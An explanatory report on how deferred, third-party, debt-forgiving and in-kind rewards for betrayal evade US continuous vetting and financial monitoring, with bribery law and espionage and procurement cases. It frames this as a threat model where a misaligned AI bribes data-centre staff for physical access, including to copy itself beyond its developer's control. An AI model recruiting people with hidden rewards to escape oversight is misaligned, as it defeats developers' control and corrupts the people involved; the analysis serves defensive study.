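# Deferred, promised and third-party rewards that financial monitoring cannot see

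## What financial monitoring of cleared workers can and cannot see

Deferred, promised and third-party rewards for betraying a duty leave little or no trace in the betrayer's financial records at the time of the betrayal. Suppose a foreign intelligence service promises a technician at a guarded data centre a fortune in five years in return for access to the building now. An investigator who checks the technician's bank and credit records today will find no sign of the deal, because the technician hasn't received any money yet.

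An offer of this kind is an inducement, which here means anything of value, monetary or not, offered to get someone to betray a duty. The trusted worker who receives the offer is the recruit, and whoever promises the later reward is the promiser. Promisers have so far been people, companies and states, but an AI system could in principle be one too. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could do a great deal over a network, but until it had good robots it would need people to open doors, carry hardware and connect cables. Vetting those people is one safeguard, and in the United States it includes checking their finances.

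### How continuous vetting works

The US government used to review people with security clearances every few years. In the early 2020s it moved to continuous vetting, in which automated systems check records about them on an ongoing basis and human reviewers look at whatever the checks find. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs most of this vetting.

Applicants for a clearance sign a form authorising the government to check their records at the outset and for as long as they stay eligible. Computers query government and commercial databases and apply a standard set of rules to the results. A record that matches a rule, such as a new arrest, produces an alert. DCSA staff decide whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing. If it is, investigators gather the facts, and adjudicators (the officials who rule on clearances) decide what to do. According to DCSA's *Continuous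 Vetting*, the outcomes range from helping the worker deal with the problem to suspending or revoking the clearance.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets vetting policy for national security jobs, treats an alert as an investigative lead. ODNI's *Continuous Evaluation Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) rules out any action against a worker without follow-up and review, so the system can act only as fast as investigators can resolve alerts. The number of open cases in which they had to resolve an alert rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform.

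The automated checks draw on seven categories of data: clearance eligibility, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit reports and commercial public records. Suspicious financial activity and credit reports are financial, as are some commercial public records, such as those of property purchases, liens and bankruptcies. ODNI does not list tax returns, payroll records or ordinary bank statements.

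The government's information from banks therefore depends largely on what they have to report. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, explains that federal law requires banks, casinos and money services businesses to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a single day, and that authorised agencies can use those reports in investigations. The threshold dates from 1970 and still stood in July 2026, when *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML reporting cutoffs* (Roland, 2026) described pressure on the Treasury to raise it. A higher threshold would mean fewer reports, so a cash bribe would be less likely to appear in one.

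Credit reports are better at revealing a motive than a reward, because they record what people owe to lenders and whether they pay on time, but little about what they earn. Katherine Herbig has studied American spies for the Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), using a database that the centre has built up since the 1980s. Her *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) found that roughly a third of the spies in each period since 1947 had turned to espionage partly because of debt. Brian Regan, an Air Force intelligence analyst, had run up more than $50,000 on credit cards before drafting letters that offered satellite intelligence to Iraq and Libya for $13 million. A lender's records would show a debt like Regan's, but not a promise to pay a recruit with sound finances in five years.

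### Who is covered in 2026

Continuous vetting nominally covers everyone with a clearance. DCSA finished enrolling them in October 2021, and its *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors under continuous vetting in fiscal 2025.

Agencies have been slower to enroll the "non-sensitive public trust" workforce, people without clearances who could still do serious damage in their jobs, for example in aviation security, law enforcement or the protection of government computer systems. Defense One (2025) gives an estimate of about a million such workers, and agencies had enrolled only 26,540 by mid-December 2024. Agencies missed the 30 September 2025 deadline for enrolling the rest, as the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, acknowledges in *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan*.

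The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts enrolment at 54% of public trust staff in April to June 2026, double the share three quarters earlier, and at 78% of the whole workforce. The Council expects to enrol most of the remaining public trust staff by the end of 2026 and everyone, including people in low-risk jobs, by September 2028. It rates its progress on managing risk as "poor". At the end of June DCSA withdrew periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, so most public trust workers still waiting for enrolment have no new review scheduled until they are enrolled.

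Such figures may be unreliable. When GAO examined clearance data from seven agencies for the third quarter of fiscal 2024, it found that 86% of the continuous vetting data was inaccurate or incomplete.

Enrolment also does not guarantee a financial check. In September 2024 a DCSA official, Heather Green, told a trade publication that the agency used credit and other financial data for clearance holders and would eventually add them for public trust staff, according to Biometric Update's *DCSA rolls out continuous vetting for ‘non-sensitive’ federal workforce*. Since then, most enrolled public trust staff have moved from the basic level of vetting to the intermediate level, which also includes clearance holders. The Performance Accountability Council does not list the records checked at each level, so it is unclear whether vetting now covers public trust workers' finances.

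This monitoring does not cover a technician at a private data centre with no government contract. Continuous vetting applies to executive-branch personnel and to contractors and others whom the government has found eligible for classified access or a sensitive position. Everyone else gets only whatever screening their employer does. This matters for AI because private companies own much of the hardware that a misaligned AI might want someone to touch.

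Financial monitoring also excludes people who have left government service, because ODNI removes workers from the system once nobody in government sponsors them. A reward paid after a recruit resigns or retires therefore goes to someone whose records the government no longer checks.

### Four ways a reward escapes the records

A financial trace is an entry in a bank, credit, tax or property record that an investigator could find. A cash bribe that goes through a bank leaves a trace almost at once, under the recruit's own name, while the recruit still holds the job. A reward can fail to leave such a trace in four ways.

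A deferred reward reaches the recruit only after the act, often after they have left the job. The classic form is a well-paid new job, as in the case of Robert Burke, the retired US admiral whom a jury convicted of bribery in 2025.

A third-party reward benefits a relative, a friend or a cause that the recruit cares about. The automated checks run on the enrolled worker, so they can miss this kind of reward. Rules that make workers disclose facts about their relatives only partly solve the problem.

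A reward can also remove a cost instead of adding income. Someone who no longer has to repay a loan is richer by the amount of the loan but has received no money. If the debt was on the worker's credit report, clearing it makes the worker look like a better risk.

Finally, the reward may be in kind (goods, services, labour or favours) or a promise of status. These rewards have value to the recruit without passing through an account.

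Real cases mix these forms of reward. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) describes how Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, passed secret information about Taiwan's defences to Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman working for a Chinese intelligence contact. Kuo put a bundle of folded banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket and paid for trips to Las Vegas and the gambling there. He also raised the prospect of a partnership in a defence consultancy, which Bergersen, who was thinking of retiring from government, hoped would be his next job. Herbig ranks money first among Bergersen's motives but also gives substantial weight to the career boost he expected. The FBI found the two men through names in another suspect's address book.

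To make the differences easier to see, every benefit in the table is worth $100,000 to the recruit, and only the form varies.

| Form of the $100,000 | How it escapes | Records it would touch | Records it would not touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash paid into the recruit's account | It does not | A bank's report of a cash transaction above $10,000; a property record if the money buys a house | The credit report, unless the money pays off debts |
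| A future job that pays $100,000 more than the recruit could otherwise earn | It comes later | The new employer's payroll and tax filings, perhaps years afterwards | Any financial record during the recruit's time in the trusted job |
| A relative's tuition | It goes to someone else | The school's accounts and the payer's bank account | The recruit's own bank, credit and property records |
| Forgiveness of a private loan | It removes a cost | The original transfer, if the loan went through a bank | Usually the credit report, because private individuals seldom report loans to credit bureaus |
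| Free work by an expert, such as a lawyer or builder | It is not money | Possibly a court filing or a building permit | Bank and credit records |

Most of these records exist, but automated vetting does not search for them. It queries only the sources on its list, and only about the person enrolled. An investigator who already suspects the recruit can obtain a school's ledger or an employer's payroll through legal process.

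Entries in a record also don't always stand out. Kuo had another source, James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer who later returned to a Pentagon job with a top secret clearance. Fondren worked as a consultant whose only client was Kuo. Between 1997 and 2008, he wrote about 30 papers for Kuo's Chinese contact, for $800 to $1,500 each. The case predates continuous vetting, but it is hard to see which of today's automated checks would have distinguished payments of that size from ordinary consulting income.

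### What bribery law covers

Bribery law covers much more than financial monitoring does. The main federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 201, makes it a crime to corruptly give, offer or promise anything of value to a public official, or to promise the official that it will go to another person or entity, in order to influence an official act or get the official to violate a duty. An official who agrees to accept such a benefit, personally or for someone else, in return for being influenced also commits a crime. Neither crime requires that anything has been paid. The maximum prison sentence is 15 years.

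The UN Convention against Corruption, which the General Assembly adopted in 2003 and nearly every country has joined, takes a similar approach. Article 15 requires member states to criminalise promising, offering or giving a public official an "undue advantage", whether directly or indirectly. The advantage can be for the official or for another person, and it need not be money.

Every row of the table could therefore be bribery if the recruit is a federal official and there is a corrupt bargain behind the reward. The promised job is something of value, the tuition benefits another person, and American courts read "anything of value" broadly enough to include a forgiven loan or free work.

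The federal statute covers people who act on behalf of a government agency, including some contractors, but not a technician who is an ordinary employee of a private company. In that case, US prosecutors would have to use other laws, such as federal fraud law or the commercial bribery statutes that many states have. Under Article 21 of the UN convention, states need only consider making bribery in the private sector a crime.

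The crime is complete when the two sides agree to the bargain, but a financial trace appears only when the promiser delivers, which may be years later or never. Until then, prosecutors need evidence of the bargain itself, such as a message, a recording or a witness. In Bergersen's case, the FBI had hidden a camera in Kuo's rental car.

### How many American spies went unpaid

No one has counted the rewards that do not appear in financial records. The closest measure is the share of known American spies who received no payment, which PERSEREC has tracked across three periods. Herbig published figures in 2008 and a fuller set in 2017, both covering only the spies for whom public sources gave information about payment.

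| When the spying began | Unpaid, 2008 study | Unpaid, 2017 study |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34% (18 of 53) | 35% (19 of 54) |
| 1980–1989 | 59% (39 of 66) | 60% (41 of 68) |
| 1990 onwards | 81% (22 of 27) | 68% (34 of 50) |

The 81% figure became well known, but it rests on 27 people, and the later figure of 68% is the better one. By either figure, the share rose steeply. The sums also shrank. Four people who began spying before 1990 made a million dollars or more, and nobody who began after that is known to have made that much.

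Herbig explains the rise in unpaid spying by interceptions and ideological motives, rather than by a move towards rewards that financial monitoring misses. Of the 94 unpaid spies across all three periods, the authorities intercepted 46 before they could hand anything over and collect payment. This happened most often in the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets and failed. Another 24 acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country or cause and did not ask for money. The remaining 24, about 14% of the 172 spies whose payment status is known, passed information without pay, and neither explanation applies to them.

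Some of those 24 may have had hidden or promised rewards, though others probably got nothing. Of the 11 Americans known in 2008 to have begun spying since 2000, none had been paid but five had hoped to be, according to an article in The Washington Times (2008) on Herbig's first set of figures.

The number could also be too low. The payment figures cover sums of money but not benefits such as a job offer or a relative's school fees, so a spy who took cash and a promise counts simply as paid. Herbig warned in the 2008 study that payments are often hard to establish and that some spies manage to hide or lie about them. Even a spy who wanted no money may have got something later. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal, gave an Israeli handler classified documents from 1979 to 1985 out of loyalty to Israel and took no money. Herbig mentions hints that someone quietly took care of him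 in retirement and again during his prosecution, which began in 2008.

The evidence on motives points more clearly towards inducements other than money. As a share of the motives PERSEREC recorded, money fell from 41% in the earliest period to 28% after 1990. The desire for recognition rose from 2% to 13%, and ingratiation, the wish to please or help someone, rose from 6% to 16%. These codings are judgements based on press reports and court papers, and some offences, such as leaks and export violations, are more common in the later period. The database also covers only people whom the authorities caught, so it would not include a recruit who accepted a promise, kept quiet and collected the reward after retirement.

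## Rewards paid after the act

Suppose an official steers a contract to a company and joins its payroll a year later. The company may have explicitly promised the job before the official acted. Or the official may have acted on a tacit expectation, knowing that the company tended to hire helpful people, although nobody had mentioned a job. Or the job may be a thank-you gift to an official who acted with no thought of a reward.

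A payroll entry looks the same whether the reward was promised, expected or unforeseen, because it does not record what people said and thought before the act. The difference matters for prevention because a reward can cause a betrayal only if the official was promised it or expected it. An unforeseen gift can still affect later conduct, since the official and any colleagues who hear of it may come to expect another.

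Explicit promises occur in espionage as well as in contracting. Moscow told Robert Hanssen and Earl Pitts, two FBI agents who spied for it, that it was setting money aside for them. American bribery law covers such promises even if the reward is never paid, but its statutes differ in how they treat thank-you gifts.

### Thank-you gifts and Snyder v. United States

In 2013, while James Snyder was mayor, Portage, Indiana, gave the truck dealer Great Lakes Peterbilt two contracts for garbage trucks, worth about $1.1 million. The next year the dealer paid Snyder $13,000. Snyder said it was a consulting fee, but federal prosecutors said it was a reward for the contracts and charged him under 18 U.S.C. 666, which covers state and local officials whose governments receive more than $10,000 a year in federal money. The statute makes it a crime for them to corruptly accept anything of value "intending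 to be influenced or rewarded" in connection with business worth at least $5,000. A jury convicted Snyder, and the judge sentenced him to 21 months.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 2024 by six votes to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that section 666 prohibits bribes, which the parties agree on before the official act, but not gratuities, which they arrange only after it. One reason he gave was that section 666 carries up to ten years in prison, while a federal official who takes a gratuity faces at most two. He doubted that Congress had meant to treat a mayor so much more harshly than a cabinet secretary. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that "rewarded" plainly describes a payment like Snyder's.

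Deferred bribes remain illegal under the majority's reading, which requires the agreement, but not the payment, to come before the act. Because the statute includes the word "rewarded", an official who made a deal beforehand cannot argue that the money came too late to influence anything. Taft (2025), a US law firm, says defence lawyers have nonetheless gained new ways to challenge section 666 charges on timing and intent. Not all such challenges succeed. In April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the corruption convictions, some of them under section 666, of Michael Madigan, who was Speaker of the Illinois House for over three decades. Judge Scudder (2026), writing for the court, found sufficient evidence and no prejudicial error in the jury instructions.

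Federal officials face a stricter rule. A separate part of the federal bribery statute, 18 U.S.C. 201(c), makes it a crime for them to accept anything of value "for or because of" an official act, even if nobody promised it. The rule also covers gifts accepted after an official leaves office. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers* (1999) that prosecutors must link the gift to a particular official act, not just to general goodwill towards a useful official.

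Prosecutors can convict an official of accepting gratuities without proving a bargain. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules in the executive branch, describes an official named Laufer, who took payments and other benefits from a company called Pinnacle and left them off several annual disclosure reports. He also lied to federal agents about the relationship and unexplained cash deposits. He pleaded guilty to accepting gratuities, and in September 2021 a court sentenced him to eight months in prison.

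In Britain, by contrast, the Bribery Act 2010 covers a reward for performing a duty improperly, even without an earlier agreement, and it applies to private employees as well as officials. The data centre technician would therefore commit a crime there by taking a thank-you payment for opening the wrong door.

### The case of Admiral Robert Burke

Robert Burke was the US Navy's second-highest officer until June 2020 and then commanded its forces in Europe and Africa. Next Jump, a New York workplace-training company, ran a pilot programme for part of the Navy in 2018 and 2019. The Navy ended the contract in late 2019 and told the company not to contact Burke directly about contracting, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia (*Retired U.S. Navy Admiral Sentenced to Six Years in Bribery Scheme*). Next Jump's co-chief executives, Charlie Kim and Meghan Messenger, had hoped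 for a much larger contract, worth about $100 million.

In April 2021 Burke spoke to the two executives over WhatsApp. According to the indictment, quoted in CBS News' *Feds charge retired 4-star Navy admiral in alleged bribery scheme* (2024), Kim said afterwards that Burke "wants to work for us, but we're asking for a deal first" and that Messenger "felt slimy". On 23 July they met for lunch in Washington, joined by a senior civilian Navy official with whom Burke was having an affair.

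The bargain took shape at that lunch, according to the prosecution's account, which Burke's jury accepted. Burke would steer a contract to Next Jump and then press other officers to award it a second, which one executive valued in the "triple digit millions". In return he would get a job after he retired. In August he gave notice that he would retire the following May.

In December 2021 Burke ordered his staff to award Next Jump a $355,000 contract to train personnel in Italy and Spain, and the company delivered the training in January. He then promoted the company to another admiral and to contacts in a foreign military, but no larger contract followed. In October 2022 he started work at Next Jump for $500,000 a year and 100,000 stock options. He resigned in January 2023, citing the return of a medical condition.

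Burke's lawyer called it "nonsensical" to offer a $500,000 job as a bribe for a contract worth less than that. The offer makes more sense if the first contract was a step towards a second one worth hundreds of times as much. Next Jump would then have been buying a chance at the larger deal, and Burke's reward would have begun only after he had tried to deliver it.

The table sets out what his own financial records would have shown of the deal at each stage.

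| Date | Event | Trace in Burke's bank and credit records | Evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Agreement at lunch | None | Kim's emailed summary of the meeting |
| December 2021 | $355,000 contract | None | Navy contract files, which would show Next Jump as the beneficiary |
| January 2022 | Training in Italy and Spain | None | Invoices and payments for the training |
| October 2022 | Burke starts the job | First salary payments | Next Jump's payroll, tax filings and record of the stock options |
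| January 2023 | Burke resigns | About $125,000 in wages since October | The same payroll and tax records |

The wage figure comes from prosecutors, as reported in The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Admiral Convicted of Bribery Over Post-Retirement Job Offer* (2025). The first payment reached Burke's bank account about 15 months after the agreement and ten months after the contract, when he had already left the Navy. It would not have looked strange, because more than 80% of retiring four-star officers go to work in the defence industry, according to Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine. An investigator would have had to compare the new employer's name with the contracts that Burke's command had awarded, and then find out when the job talks began.

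Burke's disclosures should have revealed the deal earlier. Officers of his rank file a public financial disclosure report, OGE Form 278e, which asks about agreements for future employment. The STOCK Act of 2012 also requires filers to notify an ethics official within three business days of starting to negotiate for an outside job. Prosecutors proved that Burke omitted the truth from his required ethics disclosure forms. He also misled the Navy about the dates, implying that he and Next Jump first discussed a job months after the contract award. According to the indictment, he told the Defense Department that he intended to "commence discussion" with the executives after retiring.

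The woman at the lunch exposed the deal. She went to officials after her relationship with Burke ended, according to *Rare Corruption Case Against 4-Star Admiral Runs Headlong into Lover's Testimony Issues* (2024). The FBI obtained warrants for cellphones in October 2023, according to a timeline in *CEOs and Counsel Speak* (2026) by Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended Messenger. By then Burke had taken the job and left it. The FBI arrested him and the two executives on 31 May 2024.

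She did not testify at Burke's trial, and her credibility was open to attack because a Virginia judge had found that she lied extensively in a divorce and custody case. Prosecutors also had Burke's interview with investigators, which lasted more than two hours, and Kim's written summaries of his meetings with Burke. *Rare Criminal Trial of a 4-Star Admiral Heats Up* (2024) reports that lawyers for Kim and Messenger said more than 70 investors had received such summaries, and argued that people who knew they were paying a bribe would hardly have circulated an account of it.

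A jury in Washington convicted Burke on 19 May 2025 of bribery, conspiracy, concealing material facts and acting on a matter in which he had a financial interest. On 16 September the judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay $322,850 in restitution and forfeit $86,748. Burke appealed. At a hearing in April 2026, one appeals judge said she could not understand why prosecutors had cut 45 minutes from the interview recording (Dreid, 2026, *DC Circ. Quizzes Gov't On Ex-Navy Admiral's Bribery Case*). The court affirmed the convictions later that year despite a potentially prejudicial error in the jury instructions (Law360, *DC Circ. Affirms Navy Admiral's Convictions, Cites Atty Error*). Burke's lawyer had said in July that efforts were under way to obtain a presidential pardon.

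Kim and Messenger's first trial ended in September 2025 with a deadlocked jury. On 18 May 2026 a second jury acquitted them of conspiracy, bribery and giving an illegal gratuity. The judge had barred both sides from telling either jury that Burke had been found guilty. According to *How 2 Execs Won 'Extraordinarily Rare' Navy Bribery Acquittal* (Bantz, 2026), the defence argued that Kim had told many people he planned to offer Burke a job, that he wanted to hire Burke whether or not the Navy gave Next Jump a contract, and that Burke had assured the pair that the talks were proper.

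The July 2021 lunch thus led to one conviction and two acquittals. The verdicts are legally compatible, since each defendant's guilt depends on their own intent, and an executive can believe an admiral's assurances that the admiral knows to be false. According to Stars and Stripes (2025), Burke said official job discussions began in May 2022, after Next Jump had finished the training, while the executives accepted that they had made him a job offer at the lunch. A cash payment in July 2021 would have been much harder for either side to explain than a job offer, which has an innocent explanation because companies hire retired admirals for many reasons.

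### Expectations that nobody puts into words

Todd Huntley, a retired Navy lawyer at Georgetown University, told Military.com that a "huge gray area" lies between a plain exchange of favours and an ordinary retirement job. He cited Admiral John Aquilino's job as an example of the ordinary kind. Aquilino joined the board of Lockheed Martin in December 2024 after retiring as head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific. Huntley said that senior officers and contractors talk "hundreds of times a day" and that it is very difficult to prove that any one conversation was improper.

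A conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. 208, covers part of this grey area. It forbids federal employees to work on a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating a job or already have an arrangement for one, and prosecutors need not prove that the job was payment for anything. The jury convicted Burke of four crimes, including this one. Prosecutors also used the law against Darleen Druyun, an Air Force official who negotiated a job with Boeing while handling its business. The law does not cover an official who merely hopes for an offer. Cooling-off rules, which bar some jobs for a time after an official leaves, can reduce the value of that hope without requiring proof of what the official was thinking.

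A tacit deal leaves no message to find, so researchers look for its effect on decisions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann did this in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), using data on US patent examiners, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many examiners later join the firms that file applications for inventors. The economists compared examiners' decisions on applications from their future employers with their decisions on other firms' applications, and with other examiners' decisions on the same firms' applications. They found that examiners granted between a tenth and a fifth more patents to the firms that later hired them.

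Later inventors cited the extra patents less than others, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that firms hire examiners who specialise in their field and that those firms file better applications. Much of the leniency went to firms that were only prospective employers, and it was strongest in years when firms were hiring. These two results fit less well with another explanation, that a firm might like a lenient examiner and offer a job the examiner never sought. They are what one would expect if examiners were trying to keep open the chance of a job.

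In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found a similar pattern in credit ratings. Analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated gave those companies inflated ratings before moving, compared with other agencies' ratings of the same companies.

The prospect of a job can also make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Their paper, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), measured toughness by how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. Lawyers who later moved to private law firms tended to get tougher results, although there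 was some sign of the opposite for a group in Washington.

The two sets of findings are consistent if officials display whatever their next employer values. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants a skilled litigator, and the best way for a government lawyer to show skill is to win. A firm that applies for patents gains more directly from an examiner who approves its applications. The incentive to be lenient therefore depends on the employer and on the work, and a job in the industry is weak evidence of a corrupt deal. All these studies also measure averages across many people, so they can show that leniency is more common among future employees, but not which examiner or analyst was lenient on purpose.

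Tacit deals depend on officials knowing, without being told, that a reward is likely. Patent firms and defence companies hire former officials openly, so serving officials can easily learn this. A foreign intelligence service or a misaligned AI could not advertise its past rewards this way, so it would usually have to make an offer, which could become evidence.

### "Option-style" corruption in China

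Chinese officials and commentators use the term "option-style corruption" (*qiquan fubai*) for deals in which an official grants a favour and collects the reward after leaving office. The name comes from stock options, which their holders can cash in later.

In 2000 China's Supreme People's Court ruled that officials are guilty of accepting bribes if they agree to take property after retirement and then use their position to help someone in return. A 2007 opinion from the court and the national prosecution service extended the rule to agreements made after the favour, as long as the official collects after leaving office. If an official takes money both before and after leaving, the whole amount counts as bribes.

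Chinese law is much stricter on thank-you gifts than the ruling in *Snyder*. Under a 2016 interpretation by the same two bodies, serving officials can be guilty of bribery if they accept property because of how they did their job, even if nobody had asked them for anything at the time. For people who have left office, the earlier rules still require an agreement to pay later. A Chinese prosecutor who finds a retired official on a company's payroll must therefore show that the two sides had a deal, which is much the same problem the prosecutors faced in Burke's case.

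Chinese courts generally treat any part of an agreed bribe that the official has not yet received as attempted bribe-taking. In July 2020, a Tianjin court gave Zhao Zhengyong, the former Communist Party chief of Shaanxi province, a death sentence with a two-year reprieve for bribes totalling about 717 million yuan. It counted about 290 million yuan of this as an attempt because he had not yet received it. China's Criminal Law allows a lighter punishment for an attempt than for a completed crime, so the date of delivery can affect the sentence. The US federal bribery statute does not distinguish between agreed and received bribes.

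The Chinese leadership has made these deals an enforcement priority. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for better ways to prevent "new types of corruption and hidden corruption", a category that includes option-style deals. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the party's anti-corruption body, still listed this category among its targets in 2025 and 2026. It has also warned of officials who resign early to take jobs with businesses they used to oversee. These statements show the authorities' priorities, but they do not measure how common the deals are or how many escape detection.

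### Moving a trace and removing it

Deferral alone only delays the financial trace. Burke's salary went through a payroll, and a foreign service that paid a recruit five years late would still have to deliver the money, which would leave a record if it reached a bank. Other rewards, such as forgiving a private cash loan, can leave no financial trace.

A later trace can be very useful to prosecutors because it supports a witness's claim that there was a promise and gives investigators a date, an amount and a payer to ask about. The two sides may also have to contact each other again to arrange delivery, which creates more messages and more chances for someone to reveal the deal.

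Delay can also make prosecution harder. Most federal crimes have a limitation period of five years, though espionage that can carry the death penalty has none. Courts often treat a conspiracy as continuing until its members collect their reward, which would help prosecutors when pay is deferred. But a salary may not count as such a reward. In *United States v. Doherty* (1989), a federal appeals court considered police officers who had won promotions by using stolen exam papers. Judge Stephen Breyer wrote that the conspiracy did not continue throughout the time the officers drew their higher pay. The same reasoning might help a recruit whose reward is an ordinary-looking job several years later.

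A financial trace can help investigators prevent harm only if it appears before the harm is done. Someone who takes cash for each of a series of secrets may leave a trace after the first payment, in time for investigators to stop the rest. With a deferred reward, the recruit can finish the whole series first. In Burke's case a court could at least order repayment, since the harm was largely financial, but nobody can take back a secret once a foreign government has read it. Similarly, if a technician gave a misaligned AI physical access that let it copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, a suspicious payment five years later might help to convict the technician, but it would not help the developer recover the copies.

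## Rewards paid to relatives and friends

A third-party reward goes to a recruit's relative or friend, or to a cause, and may never appear in the recruit's own accounts, whereas a deferred reward appears there once it is paid. A third-party reward works as an inducement only if the recruit values the benefit and knows what it is for. For example, a company that finds work for an official's brother gains no influence over the official if the two hate each other or the official never learns why the brother was hired.

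The beneficiary doesn't need to know about the bargain. A student, for example, might believe that a stranger's money is a scholarship and so be unable to reveal the bargain behind it.

The reward's value to the recruit depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose the data centre technician was about to pay $100,000 for a daughter's degree and someone else pays instead. The technician is $100,000 better off, almost as if they had received cash, but the only sign in their bank records is the missing tuition payment. If the technician could not have afforded the degree, those records look the same with or without the reward, and its value depends on how much the technician cares about the daughter's education.

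If a recruit controls a relative's account and spends the money paid into it, the reward is the recruit's own. Investigators can follow that money through the account to the recruit, whereas a third-party reward stays with the relative.

### School fees in Shanghai

Candace Claiborne, a State Department office manager with a top secret clearance, served several tours in China. A younger man, whom court papers call Co-Conspirator A, lived with her there for long periods. The Washington Times (2019) reported that, according to prosecutors, some of the gifts in the case went to a "close family member".

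In 2007 Claiborne asked a Shanghai businessman to help the young man find a teaching job. The FBI believes that the businessman, who ran a spa and a restaurant, worked for the Shanghai branch of China's civilian intelligence service, as did a colleague Claiborne met in 2012. O'Brien's *Criminal Complaint* (2017), an FBI agent's sworn statement, describes what the two men gave and asked for. In April 2011 Claiborne received $2,480 by wire. A month later the businessman asked her how the US government privately judged the economic talks it had just held with China. She sent him public information, and he replied that his contacts wanted what they could not find on the internet. She received another $580 in July.

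The young man received much more. From July 2012 the agents paid 76,500 yuan (about $12,100) for registration and three semesters at a fashion school in Shanghai. They also paid for a furnished flat, a monthly allowance, flights home and a holiday in Thailand. They had promised to fund the whole three-year course, which cost about $47,400, so part of the reward was still to come. The arrangement ended in August 2013, when he left China after allegedly committing a serious crime. The agents had persuaded the police not to pursue him.

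Claiborne's own bank account would have shown the two wires, totaling $3,060, but not the tuition or the flat. She clearly knew why the men were paying. In June 2013 she reminded the young man that he was in China "on someone else's dime". She later told the FBI that, because the men were helping him, she felt she should tell them something, but "nothing compromising". She insisted she had passed on only unclassified information. According to the Justice Department's *Former State Department Employee Sentenced for Conspiring with Chinese Agents*, she gave the men copies of internal documents on subjects from economics to visits by dignitaries.

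The analyst Peter Mattis argued in *This Is How Chinese Spying Inside the U.S. Government Really Works* (The National Interest) that the young man gave Chinese intelligence emotional leverage over Claiborne. Her emails support this. In February 2012 she worried about putting "my neck or your neck in a noose". The young man told her to stop worrying about what she owed, then wrote to the businessman that he was coming to Shanghai whether she agreed or not. Unlike cash in the recruit's own account, a beneficiary who deals directly with whoever promised the reward can thus keep a reluctant recruit in the arrangement.

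O'Brien does not explain what first led the FBI to Claiborne. In July 2015, agents with court permission searched a storage unit she rented and found a journal in which she had written that she could "Generate 20k in 1 year" with the businessman. That September she asked him for $5,000, then put the transfer on hold because her clearance was up for renewal. She told the vetting investigator that the young man's only trip abroad had been to Africa. The State Department renewed her clearance in February 2016. The renewal was not necessarily a failure of vetting, because the FBI was already investigating her and a refusal might have alerted her.

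In January 2017 an undercover FBI agent posing as a Chinese intelligence officer visited her at home and thanked her for her help. She did not deny having helped. She pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiracy to defraud the United States, and a judge sentenced her to 40 months in prison and fined her $40,000.

### Jobs for officials' children

Darleen Druyun was the US Air Force's top career procurement officer. In 2000 Boeing hired her daughter and her future son-in-law at her request, according to the Justice Department. Boeing paid their salaries through its payroll, and the money did not pass through Druyun's accounts. In September 2002 the daughter contacted Michael Sears, Boeing's chief financial officer, and secret talks followed about a job for Druyun. During the talks, Druyun was overseeing negotiations to lease 100 Boeing tanker aircraft for $20 billion, according to a news release carried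 by the Defense Department (2004). The job came with $250,000 a year and a $50,000 signing bonus, according to Air Force OSI's *$615M Boeing settlement 1* (2020).

Druyun later admitted agreeing to a higher price for the tankers than she thought appropriate, as a "parting gift" to Boeing. Government Executive's *Path to Perdition* (2004) also describes a $100 million settlement over late work on NATO radar aircraft. Druyun said the terms had been too generous to Boeing and that her relatives' jobs were one reason she accepted them.

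Her own job prospects complicate both of those decisions. A clearer example is her choice of Boeing over four competitors in 2001 for a contract worth about $4 billion to modernise C-130 transport planes. She made that choice a year before the talks about her own job, and she told the court that she had felt indebted to Boeing for employing the couple.

The relatives' jobs were not secret. HeraldNet reported that after the Pentagon's inspector general began investigating the tanker deal, a conservative research group in Washington compiled a list of Druyun's ties to Boeing, including the couple's jobs and the sale of her house to a Boeing lawyer working on the lease. Boeing (2004) said its internal investigation had uncovered misconduct in her hiring. It dismissed her and another executive in November 2003 and reported the matter to the authorities.

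At first Druyun admitted only to improper job talks. She confessed to favouring Boeing after failing a polygraph test, and received nine months in prison, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2004). Polygraphs are unreliable, so the confession is much better evidence than the test. Without the confession, prosecutors would have had little to connect the suspicious relationships to the procurement decisions.

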